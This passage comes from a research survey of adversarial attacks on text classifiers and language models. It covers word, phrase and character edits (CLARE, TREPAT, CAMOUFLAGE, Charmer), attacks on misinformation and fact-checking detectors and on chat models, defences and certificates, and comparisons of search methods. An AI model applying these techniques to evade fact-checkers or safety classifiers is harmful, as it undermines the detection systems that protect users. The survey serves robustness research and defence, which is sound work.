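where p is the language model's probability for the word and sim the similarity to the original text x, measured in a 15-word window around the edit. A later attack that reuses the three actions, *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), gives CLARE's thresholds as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. Because probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can pass the first test for any gap. The attack queries the victim with each surviving candidate and picks the word that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability.

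One of Li and colleagues' examples is a news item about the resignation of "the government's cybersecurity chief". At the word "cybersecurity", the three actions give the following gaps and leading candidates.

| Action | Masked phrase | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence |
| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program |
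| Merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist, secretary |

Suppose the victim model gives the correct topic a probability of 0.90 for the original text. The best replacement ("intelligence") lowers it to 0.60, the best insertion ("defense") to 0.70, and the best merge ("secretary") to 0.40. The attack keeps only the merge at this position, with a score of −0.40. It does the same at every other word, always starting from the original text, producing a list of at most one action per position.

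It then applies the actions in order of score, starting with the merge that produces "The government's secretary". If the label changes, the attack stops. Otherwise, it adds the next action. The merge counts as two modified words because "secretary" is neither of the words it replaces, whereas merging to "chief" would have counted as one.

BAE ranks positions by the effect of deleting each word, before it generates any candidate edits. CLARE ranks positions by the effect of the actual edit, which takes more queries but avoids positions with no good candidate. However, CLARE measures each edit separately and never undoes one. In the earlier example with edits A, B and C, where only B and C together succeed, CLARE would apply A, then B, then C, and fail.

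Li and colleagues point out that the three actions together can turn any text into any other. Their attack is much more limited because it allows only one action per position. It also merges words only within noun phrases, to keep the grammar intact.

### How much the extra actions add

Li and colleagues ran the attacks against BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts per dataset, none longer than 100 words. The baselines included TextFooler and BERT-Attack, a greedy attack that replaces words with BERT's predictions. The table gives success rates, with modification rates in parentheses, both in per cent.

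| Dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 77.0 (16.6) | 71.8 (10.7) | 79.7 (10.3) |
| AG's News | 56.1 (23.3) | 63.4 (7.9) | 79.1 (6.1) |
| SST2 | 89.8 (14.9) | 87.8 (8.1) | 97.8 (7.5) |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 56.2 (24.9) | 60.7 (9.1) | 65.8 (7.0) |

On AG's News, CLARE's texts had an average perplexity of 86, compared with 91 for BERT-Attack, 331 for TextFooler and 63 for the original texts.

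Crowd workers then compared CLARE with TextFooler on 300 news items that both had attacked successfully, with five judgements per item. They preferred CLARE's version for closeness in meaning in 56% of judgements and TextFooler's in 16%. For fluency, they preferred CLARE's in 43% and TextFooler's in 9%. The workers' own topic labels matched the official ones on 68% of CLARE's texts, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the unedited items, so neither attack seems to have changed many labels. Workers disagreed with some official labels even on unedited items because topics such as business and technology overlap.

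To compare the actions, Li and colleagues ran CLARE on AG's News with each action by itself. They also removed each filter in turn.

| Version | Success (%) | Modification rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions | 79.1 | 6.1 | 86.0 |
| Insert only | 68.1 | 7.2 | 93.1 |
| Replace only | 66.7 | 7.7 | 85.6 |
| Merge only | 47.2 | 6.2 | 95.3 |
| All three, no similarity filter | 82.4 | 6.9 | 86.8 |
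| All three, no probability filter | 95.7 | 6.8 | 162.8 |

Adding insertion and merging to replacement raises the success rate by 12.4 points, about twice the gain that insertion and removal brought to Fraud's Bargain Attack. It also lowers the modification rate and leaves perplexity almost unchanged. Both runs use the same search rule and thresholds, and with 1,000 texts the gap is far too large to be chance. This attack has no Markov chain, and it provides the clearest evidence so far that a wider set of edits helps.

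The experiment does not show how much merging adds, because Li and colleagues did not test replacement and insertion together without it. Merging might add several points or almost none. When each operation is used alone, merging does worst, partly because it can act only on noun phrases.

Dropping the probability filter raises success by 16.6 points, more than the extra actions do, at the price of nearly double the perplexity.

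Li and colleagues also retrained classifiers on CLARE's examples. For a BERT classifier with the full AG's News training set, CLARE's success rate fell by 18 points and ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points. For a TextCNN trained on a tenth of the data, the success rate fell by only 3.5 points, from 99%.

### Weaker results as a baseline

CLARE does worse in other teams' experiments. In the Rewrite and Rollback tests, it succeeded on only 28.8% of AG's News texts. Those tests required a similarity of at least 0.95, which probably explains most of the drop, since CLARE aims for 0.7 and its successful news texts averaged 0.76 in Li and colleagues' measurements.

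The Fraud's Bargain experiments are harder to explain. CLARE reached 71.3% on AG's News with a BERT-type victim, only 8 points below the original result, but its modification rate was 14.2% instead of 6.1% and its perplexity was 233 instead of 86. If Ni and colleagues used the ready-made version of CLARE in TextAttack, its settings may explain part of the difference. That version requires a probability of only 0.0005 for a replacement, a tenth of the original threshold, and sets no minimum for an insertion, though it limits each gap to 50 candidates. It also doesn't apply the similarity check to texts shorter than 15 words.

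Looser probability filters would account for much of the extra perplexity, as they did in Li and colleagues' test. But they should also have raised the success rate, and it fell. The toolkit also forbids changes to very common words such as "the", which pushes the success rate down. The victim model may matter too. On AG's News it was a small RoBERTa, the same kind of model that CLARE uses to fill gaps. When Li and colleagues used BERT to attack BERT, the modification rate rose from 6.1% to 8.3%, although success hardly changed. These differences would make the lower figures a poor guide to the published attack, but they wouldn't fully explain them.

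The toolkit's version also searches differently, testing all remaining edits again after each change instead of ranking them once. This may be why it took 130.5 seconds per text on Emotion in Ni and colleagues' tests, while Li and colleagues' program took about seven seconds for a news item more than twice as long.

BAE baselines may not insert words at all. The version in TextAttack only replaces words, and OpenAttack, a similar toolkit, sets BAE's insertion rate to zero by default. Ni and colleagues describe BAE as replacing and inserting words, but if they used one of these ready-made versions, its 19.5% success rate on AG's News came from replacement alone. Researchers still use both BAE and CLARE for comparison. *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a detector of malicious web requests, includes CLARE and correctly labels its BAE as the replacement-only version.

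### Phrase edits from a prompted language model

A more recent attack, the beam search of Fazla and colleagues, can also delete words. It fooled the victim models on almost every text in most tests. In a human evaluation of fact-checking examples, however, only 7% kept the original meaning and 30% were nonsensical, which Fazla and colleagues attribute largely to deletion. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) targets programs that detect adversarial texts. It greedily inserts words near those that matter most to the classifier. This lowered the accuracy of three detectors by 26 to 48 points on average, while the classifier's own accuracy changed by less than three points.

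In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) generate edits by prompting a large language model. Their attack, TREPAT, which was still under revision in 2025, splits a text into short fragments and has the model rephrase each one, for example in a more informal style. A whole rephrasing usually changes more than necessary, so TREPAT compares it with the original by edit distance and breaks it into separate changes.

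In one example, the model rewrote "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" with three changes: "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". The second change replaces three words with two, which neither a word swap nor a single merge could do. A beam search of width 5 then tries the changes one at a time and in combination, guided by the victim's scores.

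TREPAT discards changes that only add or only delete words. Such changes often occur when the model has moved a phrase elsewhere in the sentence, and applying only half of the move would lose or repeat information.

Przybyła and colleagues allowed each attack 50 queries per text, to imitate a social media site that blocks an account after too many attempts. The table gives success rates against BERT in per cent. "Whole rephrasing" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the model's output without breaking it up.

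| Task | Average words | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT | Whole rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 56.3 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9 | 10.1 | 44.4 | 64.4 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 30.0 |

BERT-Attack never succeeds on the news articles because it uses one query per word to rank the words by importance and reaches the query limit before it makes an edit. When it tried words in random order instead, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. The limit would be just as restrictive for Fraud's Bargain Attack, which needs about 78 queries to score a 38-word text and its first proposed edit. With 250 queries per text, BeamAttack overtook TREPAT, so TREPAT's advantage depends on a tight limit.

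Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best baseline, without knowing which was which. Where they had a preference, they chose TREPAT for preserving meaning in 64 to 75% of cases, depending on the task. The results were closer for how natural the language sounded, and on fact-checking they preferred the baseline in 60% of cases because TREPAT's model sometimes repeated or misplaced information.

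These experiments support editing phrases when queries are scarce, but they don't isolate the effect of changing a text's length. Przybyła and colleagues never limited TREPAT to changes that keep the number of words the same, and its candidates come from a much larger language model than those of the competing methods.

In *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025), one language model rewrites a false claim instead of making separate edits, and a second uses the failed attempts to improve the first one's instructions. The attack uses only the victim's labels and about ten queries. It succeeded on 46.9% of claims on average against four fact-checking systems, two of them commercial, while existing attacks reached at most 26.6%. Simplifying the text before checking it cut the attack's effectiveness by up to 65%.

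## Editing characters instead of words

Most of the attacks described so far take their candidate edits from a thesaurus or a language model. Character-level attacks need neither, because their candidates are the symbols of an alphabet. The difficulty is that there are many places to try them. A text of 100 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space) allows 100 deletions, 100 × 26 = 2,600 substitutions and, with 101 gaps, 101 × 27 = 2,727 insertions. That makes 5,427 single edits, though some produce the same text. For example, deleting either "l" from "dull" gives "dul".

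The effect of a character edit is also hard to predict. Most current classifiers process text as tokens, which are whole words or common fragments of words, and one edit can change where the tokenizer splits the text. In one successful attack on BERT, "it's a charming and often affecting journey" became "it's a %harming and often affecting journey". BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so the model receives a percent sign followed by "harming". Another symbol in the same place might have had no effect, so the attacker learns little about other symbols by testing one.

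### Ranking words, then adding a typo

The first black-box character attacks kept the word ranking used in word-swap attacks. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which puts a simple typo into the highest-ranked words. On eight datasets, it reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level LSTM and 48% for a character-level convolutional network.

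*TextBugger* (2018) describes an attack that tries several changes to each important word, including whole-word replacements, and keeps the best. The attack worked against commercial text-analysis services from Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Part of its strength comes from characters outside the victim model's vocabulary. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran it against BERT on five tasks, 17 to 50% of the texts it produced contained an "unknown" token, which stands in for anything BERT's vocabulary can't represent.

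Neither attack updates its ranking after an edit, and ranking words does not show which letter to change. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) ranked the characters themselves. Changing five of them reduced a character-based network's accuracy to that of random guessing, but the attack could not insert characters. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) searched for the most harmful character edit without ranking first. A single edit cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, but this kind of search is slow on long texts.

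### Charmer: three edits as one operation

Charmer, a 2024 attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, treats insertion, deletion and substitution as a single operation. It first puts a blank marker into every gap, so "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_", which has 11 positions. An edit replaces the symbol at one position. Replacing a letter with another letter is a substitution, replacing a marker with a letter is an insertion, and replacing a letter with a marker is a deletion. Removing the remaining markers gives the new text.

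This covers every text at edit distance 1. A 100-character text has 201 positions, and each can take any of 28 symbols, including the marker, which makes 5,628 combinations. Of these, 201 replace a symbol with itself, leaving the 5,427 edits counted above.

Charmer narrows the positions before it tries the alphabet. Each round has two steps:

1. It puts a space at each position in turn, or deletes the space if there is one already, and records the victim's loss, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct label.
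2. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss, tries every symbol at each of them, and moves to the text with the highest loss overall.

If the label has not changed, Charmer ranks the positions of the new text and starts another round, up to 10 edits (20 on AG's News). A later round can change or undo an earlier edit. But the symbols it tries include the one already in place, so the unchanged text is always a candidate and Charmer never moves to a worse one. If it reaches a local optimum, it keeps the same text for the remaining rounds.

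Abad Rocamora and colleagues report times instead of query counts, but the counts can be estimated from their algorithm. An average SST2 sentence has 214 positions, and the alphabet has 55 symbols. Each round ranks the positions with about 214 queries, then tests changes at the best 20 with another 20 × 56 = 1,120, for a total of about 1,334. Testing every symbol at every position would take 12,000. A successful attack makes 1.47 edits on average, so it needs roughly 2,000 queries. A faster version keeps only the best position and needs about 270 queries per round. Neither version could finish its first ranking of an average SST2 sentence within the 50 queries that Przybyła and colleagues allowed.

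The table gives success rates against BERT as percentages, with the average number of character edits in parentheses. In MNLI and RTE, BERT has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextFooler | Pruthi and colleagues | Charmer-Fast | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 60.5 (11.8) | 50.9 (19.8) | 79.0 (53.2) | 90.0 (6.3) | 95.9 (4.9) | 98.5 (3.7) |
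| MNLI | 84.9 (2.3) | 85.4 (4.2) | 92.3 (9.8) | 57.6 (1.3) | 100 (1.2) | 100 (1.1) |
| QNLI | 71.6 (4.5) | 75.8 (8.2) | 80.6 (23.4) | 17.7 (1.6) | 94.7 (2.2) | 97.7 (1.9) |
| RTE | 65.7 (1.6) | 74.1 (3.4) | 79.6 (7.4) | 62.2 (1.2) | 89.6 (1.4) | 97.0 (1.6) |
| SST2 | 81.4 (3.7) | 68.5 (6.0) | 95.2 (17.2) | 90.9 (2.2) | 100 (1.7) | 100 (1.5) |

Charmer has the highest success rate on every task, tying with its faster version on two. Against two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, Charmer succeeded on 96 to 100% of texts. The edit counts make TextFooler look worse than it is, because swapping one word counts as several character edits. The attack of Pruthi and colleagues is not allowed to change parts of each word, which probably explains its low success rate on QNLI. Some of Charmer's successes are doubtful. In one MNLI example, it changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched",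 which removes the negation.

Charmer's most common edits are insertions of punctuation marks and other symbols. This suggests insertion matters a great deal, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues don't report a run that uses only substitution, so there is no measure of how much insertion adds.

They also attacked two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna. The prompt asked, for example, whether a review was positive or negative, and the attack used the model's probabilities for the possible answers as scores. To save time, Charmer-Fast first masked each token to find the ten most important, then searched only within those.

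| Task | Llama 2: best rival | Llama 2: Charmer-Fast | Vicuna: best rival | Vicuna: Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 85.8 | 95.5 (2.6) | 64.0 | 91.9 (2.5) |
| QNLI | 64.0 | 93.5 (2.4) | 56.7 | 98.4 (2.0) |
| RTE | 90.8 | 97.1 (1.7) | 82.8 | 89.1 (1.6) |

Two or three character edits were therefore enough to change most answers from models far larger than BERT. The figures for the competing methods are less certain, because TextFooler's 64.0% appears twice, with the same edit distance, similarity and time, for different models and tasks. One of the two results is probably a copying error.

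Charmer's texts rarely worked on a model other than the one they were made for. The best transfer rate between BERT-type classifiers was 55%, on MNLI, and no pair of models exceeded 10% on AG's News.

### What a Markov chain over characters would need

A search of preprints found no attack on a text classifier that combines character edits with Metropolis-Hastings, Markov chain Monte Carlo or simulated annealing. The chains of Zhang and colleagues and Ni and colleagues edit whole words. The most similar method is a genetic search in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020), which combines word replacements with character errors.

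Charmer's single operation would make a convenient proposal distribution. Suppose the chain picks one of the 201 positions and one of the 28 symbols uniformly at random. It then proposes a particular insertion with probability 1/(201 × 28). The resulting text has 101 characters and 203 positions, so the chain proposes the deletion that undoes the insertion with probability 1/(203 × 28). The correction factor in the acceptance rule is therefore 201/203, or 0.99, compared with ten in the earlier example with words. Double letters don't change this factor, because there are as many ways to add an "l" to a run as to remove one from the longer run.

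Each such proposal takes one query, so a chain could test more than 1,300 of them with the queries that one Charmer round uses on SST2. The chain could instead favour the positions that most affect the victim model's output, but it would then need to rank positions again for every proposed text, as Fraud's Bargain Attack does, using about 200 queries each time.

The target distribution is harder to design. The 2019 attack's target rewards probability under a language model, so it would penalise typos heavily. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A chain with that target would prefer the edit that reverses the meaning to the harmless typo. A character chain would need to reward small edit distances instead, for example with

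π(x′) ∝ exp[β · L(x′)] if d(x, x′) ≤ k, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the victim's loss as Charmer defines it, d is the edit distance, k is the largest number of edits allowed, and β sets how strongly the chain prefers texts close to misclassification.

A mild penalty for each edit could not replace the limit k. A 100-character text has about 5,300 distinct neighbours at distance 1 and about 14 million at distance 2. Unless the penalty for the second edit cut a text's weight by a factor of more than 2,000, the chain would usually drift towards heavily edited texts. Even with the limit, the chain would need a step that removes unnecessary edits, like the one in the Reversible Jump Attack.

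### Can a spell checker undo the attack?

Character attacks should fail if a program corrects the typos before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues built a word-recognition model to do this, trained on random insertions, deletions, swaps and keyboard slips. It raised their BERT classifier's accuracy after one chosen edit from 45.8% to 75%, and it worked better than ordinary spell checkers or adversarial training. In 2020, Jones and colleagues proposed a stricter defence called robust encodings. It gives a group of similarly spelled words a single code, so many typos leave the classifier's input unchanged.

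Both teams tested against attackers who followed five rules: never edit the same word twice, leave a word's first letter alone, leave its last letter alone, skip words of fewer than four letters, and use only lowercase English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer on SST2 with all five rules, then dropped one rule at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Rules | Word recognition | Robust encodings |
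|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| Without "skip short words" | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| Without "never the same word twice" | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Without "leave the last letter" | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| Without "leave the first letter" | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Without "lowercase letters only" | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

Robust encodings stop almost every attack that follows the rules, but none that ignores them. A space in the middle of a word is particularly effective against word recognition, which turned "ch rming" into "cold running". A filter for stray spaces and odd symbols might catch many of these edits but would not be enough, because attacks limited to lowercase letters succeeded on 72 to 99% of texts when they could also change a word's first or last letter. The defences also reduced accuracy on unedited sentences from 92.4% to 88.5% with word recognition and to 83.9% with robust encodings.

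Adversarial training did better in the same experiments. On SST2, one character edit could mislead an ordinary BERT classifier on 64.0% of sentences, but on only 20.3% after training on Charmer's examples. Accuracy on unedited sentences dropped by about five points. This training didn't protect against TextFooler's word swaps, which succeeded on 95.2% of sentences both before and after. Training on a word-level attack reduced TextFooler's success to 71.4% but left the classifier slightly more vulnerable to character edits.

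### Guarantees within an edit distance

When Charmer fails on a text, an edit that it never tried might still succeed. A *certificate* rules this out by proving that no text within a given edit distance changes the prediction. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compute one for small convolutional networks that read characters. Their method, LipsLev, finds an upper bound G on how far one edit can move the margin, which is the correct label's score minus a wrong label's. The certified distance is then

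⌊margin / G⌋,

using the wrong label for which this number is smallest. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label.

These certificates were compared with Charmer and with an exhaustive check of every possible edit. The figures are the percentage of AG's News texts that the classifier still labels correctly, and its accuracy on unedited texts is 74.8%.

| Edits allowed | After Charmer's attack | Exhaustive check | Certified |
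|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 38.80 |
| 2 | 46.47 | too slow to run | 13.93 |

With one edit, the exhaustive check found a successful attack that Charmer had missed on only about one text in 1,000. A search for a single edit can't get stuck in a local optimum, so Charmer can fail only if the right position is not among its top 20. With two edits, the true robust accuracy lies between 13.93%, the lower limit from the certificate, and 46.47%, the upper limit from the attack. Nobody has closed this gap, because the exhaustive check already covered up to 85,686 texts for a single edit and would have to cover far more for two.

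LipsLev takes at most about a hundredth of a second per text, but it requires a much weaker classifier. With ordinary training, one network classified 87% of SST2 validation sentences correctly, and LipsLev certified none of them. Limiting G to 1 reduced accuracy to 67% and allowed LipsLev to certify 7% of the sentences. Always guessing the more common label would be right 56% of the time. The method also doesn't cover transformers such as BERT, partly because it doesn't bound how much an edit can change a tokenizer's output.

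Random deletion works with any classifier. In the method of *RS-Del* (2023), the defender makes many copies of the input, deletes each element of a copy with probability p, classifies the copies and takes a vote. If the deletions happen to remove every edited element, the original and the attacked text leave the same remainder. For r edits this happens with probability at least p^r, so if a label wins a share μ of the votes on the original, its share on the attacked text is at least

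μ − 1 + p^r.

With two labels, the prediction is safe as long as this stays above one half. For example, if the deletion rate p is 0.9 and μ is 0.99, the certificate covers six edits. Even a unanimous vote would cover only six at this rate. A higher rate would cover more, but it would leave the classifier even less than the tenth of the text it now works from. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, because the defender estimates μ from a sample of copies.

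*CERT-ED* (2024) applies the idea to text classifiers, and *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary. Both count edits in tokens rather than characters. A one-character typo that splits one token into three counts as three token edits, so a certificate for two token edits would not cover it.

### Typos and current language models

Random typos do limited harm to simple classification. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages with typos that imitate keyboard slips. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed on a task like SNLI but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on reading comprehension. These typos harmed performance less than random letter changes did, possibly because the models' training data contained similar human errors.

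Character edits hurt reasoning more, even in much stronger models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put one typo into 10% of the words in each question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 90.8% over four benchmarks to 81.5% with keyboard slips and 85.8% with swapped letters. In its reasoning mode, keyboard slips caused a larger drop, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Inserting filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models they tested. *Brittlebench* (2026) also reports losses of several points from typos and spacing changes, even for the largest models it covers, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

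Zhu and colleagues argue that typos reduce accuracy by breaking words into unusual tokens. Typos also lengthen the input, so the researchers compared keyboard slips with harmless padding that added the same number of tokens. Llama 3.1 8B solved 64.2% of 500 maths problems with the slips, 66.2% with the padding and 69.4% with neither. The two-point gap between slips and padding could easily be chance, and the main experiment had recorded a much larger fall, to 51.8%, for the same model, task and typo rate. Their stronger evidence is a regression on 4,160 examples, in which token fragmentation was the best single predictor of a right answer turning wrong.

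Results on decision models, which choose among options described in the input, fit this explanation. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares 16 kinds of character change and finds that those that added more tokens also tended to lose more right answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Adding an invisible space after every character made one model lose 72% of its right answers, although a reader would see no difference. But changes that affect more characters usually add more tokens too, so the correlation can't separate the effect of the added tokens from the effect of the number of characters changed.

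Zhu and colleagues report that spell checking didn't consistently restore these models' accuracy either, and neither did asking a stronger model to repair the text.

Fewer studies search for the most harmful typos. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, sampled typos in the important words of a question and kept the edit most likely to cause a wrong answer. They ran the search on open models, and the resulting questions also notably lowered the accuracy of larger closed models. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, searched for typos against Laya, an open decision model, and found that a single typo could overturn a decision the model had given a probability of 0.9999. In exploratory runs, training with typing noise improved accuracy on noisy text without reducing it on clean text.

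GPT-5.4's losses come from random typos, so a search could do at least as much damage with the same number of edits. Charmer would be hard to apply to such a model if the interface returned only a written answer, because the attack needs a score for every edit it tries.

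## Comparing search methods on the same set of allowed edits

Most results so far compare complete attacks, which differ both in the edits they allow and in how they search among those edits. Separating the two effects takes at least four runs, with two search methods each tried on the same two sets of edits.

Yoo and colleagues ran these combinations for word-swap attacks, and their results show that comparing two attacks can mislead when they differ in both search method and substitutes. On Yelp reviews classified by BERT, particle swarm search with substitutes from HowNet succeeds 96.6% of the time, compared with 39.5% for greedy search over near neighbours in a word-vector space. But greedy search with the HowNet substitutes reaches 93.2%, so about 54 of the 57 points come from the larger set of substitutes and only 3 from the search.

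Some published comparisons have tested attacks under different constraints. The TextFooler paper compares TextFooler with the genetic attack, although TextFooler filters its texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack uses a language model. TextAttack's documentation page *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples* advises against comparing the toolkit's ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ. This warning applies to Ni and colleagues, who used TextAttack to run the attacks they compared with their own Markov-chain attacks.

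### The same searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues attacked 1,000 Yelp reviews, 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs and 500 short film reviews. The victims were BERT on all three datasets and an LSTM on the two review datasets. Each search method ran in three search spaces, for a total of 15 comparisons:

- *Embedding*: near neighbours in a vector space adjusted to bring synonyms together, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word.
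- *HowNet*: substitutes with the same basic units of meaning, and no such limit on the word vectors.
- *WordNet*: synonyms from the thesaurus.

In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced, and the edited text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. No search could change a word twice or change very common words. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp, in per cent, with the average number of queries per successful attack in parentheses.

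| Search | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9 (61) | 72.3 (279) | 53.9 (118) |
| Importance ranking | 33.2 (187) | 92.3 (344) | 55.3 (232) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3 (259) | 95.1 (1,300) | 58.2 (395) |
| Genetic | 37.6 (5,098) | 89.3 (11,015) | 62.1 (8,257) |
| Greedy | 39.5 (810) | 93.2 (3,668) | 63.2 (1,480) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 (5,546) | 95.6 (19,810) | 67.3 (9,674) |
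| Particle swarm | 47.2 (20,279) | 96.6 (62,346) | 74.9 (28,971) |

With embedding substitutes, particle swarm search has a success rate 14 percentage points higher than importance ranking, but it needs 108 times as many queries. Greedy search outperforms the genetic algorithm in every column with far fewer queries. In the 15 comparisons with width-8 beam search, the genetic algorithm uses more queries in 11 and has a higher success rate in only one.

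Particle swarm and the width-8 beam search had the highest success rates overall. On average, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as the beam search (10.8 times if one extreme case is included), and its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher. Nearly all of that gain comes from Yelp, which has the longest texts. Particle swarm leads by an average of 2.8 points in the six Yelp comparisons and 0.1 points in the other nine.

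Even beam search, which keeps eight texts instead of one, beats greedy search by only about 2.1 points on average. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately *submodular*, meaning that an edit adds less to the score the more edits the text already contains. Greedy search does well on such problems. The earlier example is not submodular, because edits B and C work only together. The small gap between greedy and beam search suggests that such cases are uncommon in these word-swap spaces.

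Ni and colleagues compared both of their Markov-chain attacks with PWWS. It ranks words by combining two numbers: how much the score changes when an "unknown" marker replaces the word, and how much the word's best substitute raises the score. The second number requires a query for every substitute, so PWWS used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Greedy search's success rate was still 1.5 points higher on average. Fraud's Bargain Attack had a similar lead over PWWS, 1.7 points, when it used only substitution, so a lead of this size does not require a Markov chain.

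### Success under a query limit

The averages above come from searches that were allowed to finish. Yoo and colleagues also measured how many texts each method had caused the model to misclassify after a given number of queries, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other datasets. On Yelp and the short film reviews, importance ranking was ahead after the first few queries, but greedy and beam search later overtook it. The genetic and particle swarm searches lagged behind.

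Trying words in random order started even faster, because ranking takes one query per word before the first edit, but ranking did better at all except the smallest query limits. The paper therefore recommends importance ranking for long texts or limited time, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

On SNLI, ranking words by importance often used more queries than it saved. With embedding substitutes, greedy search against BERT succeeded on 19.8% of texts with 7 queries, while importance ranking succeeded on 19.3% with 22. When most words have no permitted substitute, testing all the substitutes takes fewer queries than ranking all the words.

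The better searches also made fewer edits. In attacks on BERT with embedding substitutes on Yelp, the width-8 beam changed 3.2% of the words in texts where every method succeeded, compared with 3.4% for greedy search and 6.5% for importance ranking. Perplexity rose by 20%, 22% and 44%, respectively.

### When random choice is almost as good

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) repeated part of this benchmark in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. They had adapted an attack from image recognition that estimates gradients by querying the victim model on slightly different inputs. It performed about as well as the existing searches, but so did some methods that hardly search.

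Their simplest baseline goes through the words in random order and tries one randomly chosen substitute for each, keeping it only if the score improves. A second version, *continued sampling*, goes through the text repeatedly until the label flips or it reaches a limit. The table shows the results against BERT on short film reviews, first with the embedding constraints and then without any constraints. Queries are in parentheses.

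| Search | Success with constraints (%) | Success without (%) | Words changed without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5 (5) | 68.3 (12) | 50.6 |
| Random, continued sampling | 17.3 (15) | 98.7 (16) | 37.5 |
| Importance ranking | 17.8 (30) | 99.6 (154) | 16.6 |
| Greedy | 20.6 (35) | 100 (1,112) | 9.2 |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8 (175) | 100 (2,504) | 8.9 |
| Particle swarm | 22.0 (2,456) | 100 (4,010) | 10.5 |

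With constraints, continued sampling came within 3.3 points of greedy search and used fewer than half as many queries. Unlike the other methods, it could change a word more than once, which gave it an advantage. Continued sampling is a form of hill climbing, which the Fraud's Bargain experiments did not include. These results suggest that hill climbing would have been a fairly strong baseline that needed few queries.

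Berger and colleagues explain the result by counting the permitted substitutes. The embedding space contains 65,713 words. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, a word has 0.72 neighbours on average, and the other constraints remove some of these. Most words have no neighbours and the rest have 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of words can change.

If the words in a 20-word review were typical of this vocabulary, an attacker could replace five or six of them, each with two or three alternatives. The search space would contain only about a thousand texts, so the attacker could try them all with fewer queries than particle swarm search used. In a space this small, a random choice is likely to be a good one, which leaves little room for any method to do better.

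Without the constraints, the attacks could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours, and nearly every method except the single pass succeeded on almost every text. Success rates therefore still didn't distinguish the searches, but the amount of editing did. Continued sampling changed 37.5% of the words, four times as many as greedy search. Many of continued sampling's successes would not have counted under the 25% limit in the Fraud's Bargain experiments.

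Berger and colleagues conclude that the victim models are too easy to fool and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. This is convincing for short texts with embedding substitutes, but they tested only one of the three search spaces. With HowNet substitutes, the choice of search changes Yoo and colleagues' results on the same film reviews by more than 30 points, from 48.8% for words in random order to 53.6% for importance ranking, 78.6% for greedy search and 82.4% for particle swarm. Whether search matters depends on how many texts the constraints allow, and a useful test needs a search space where random choice and at least some of the search methods fall clearly short of the best possible result.

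### Finding the important words with fewer queries

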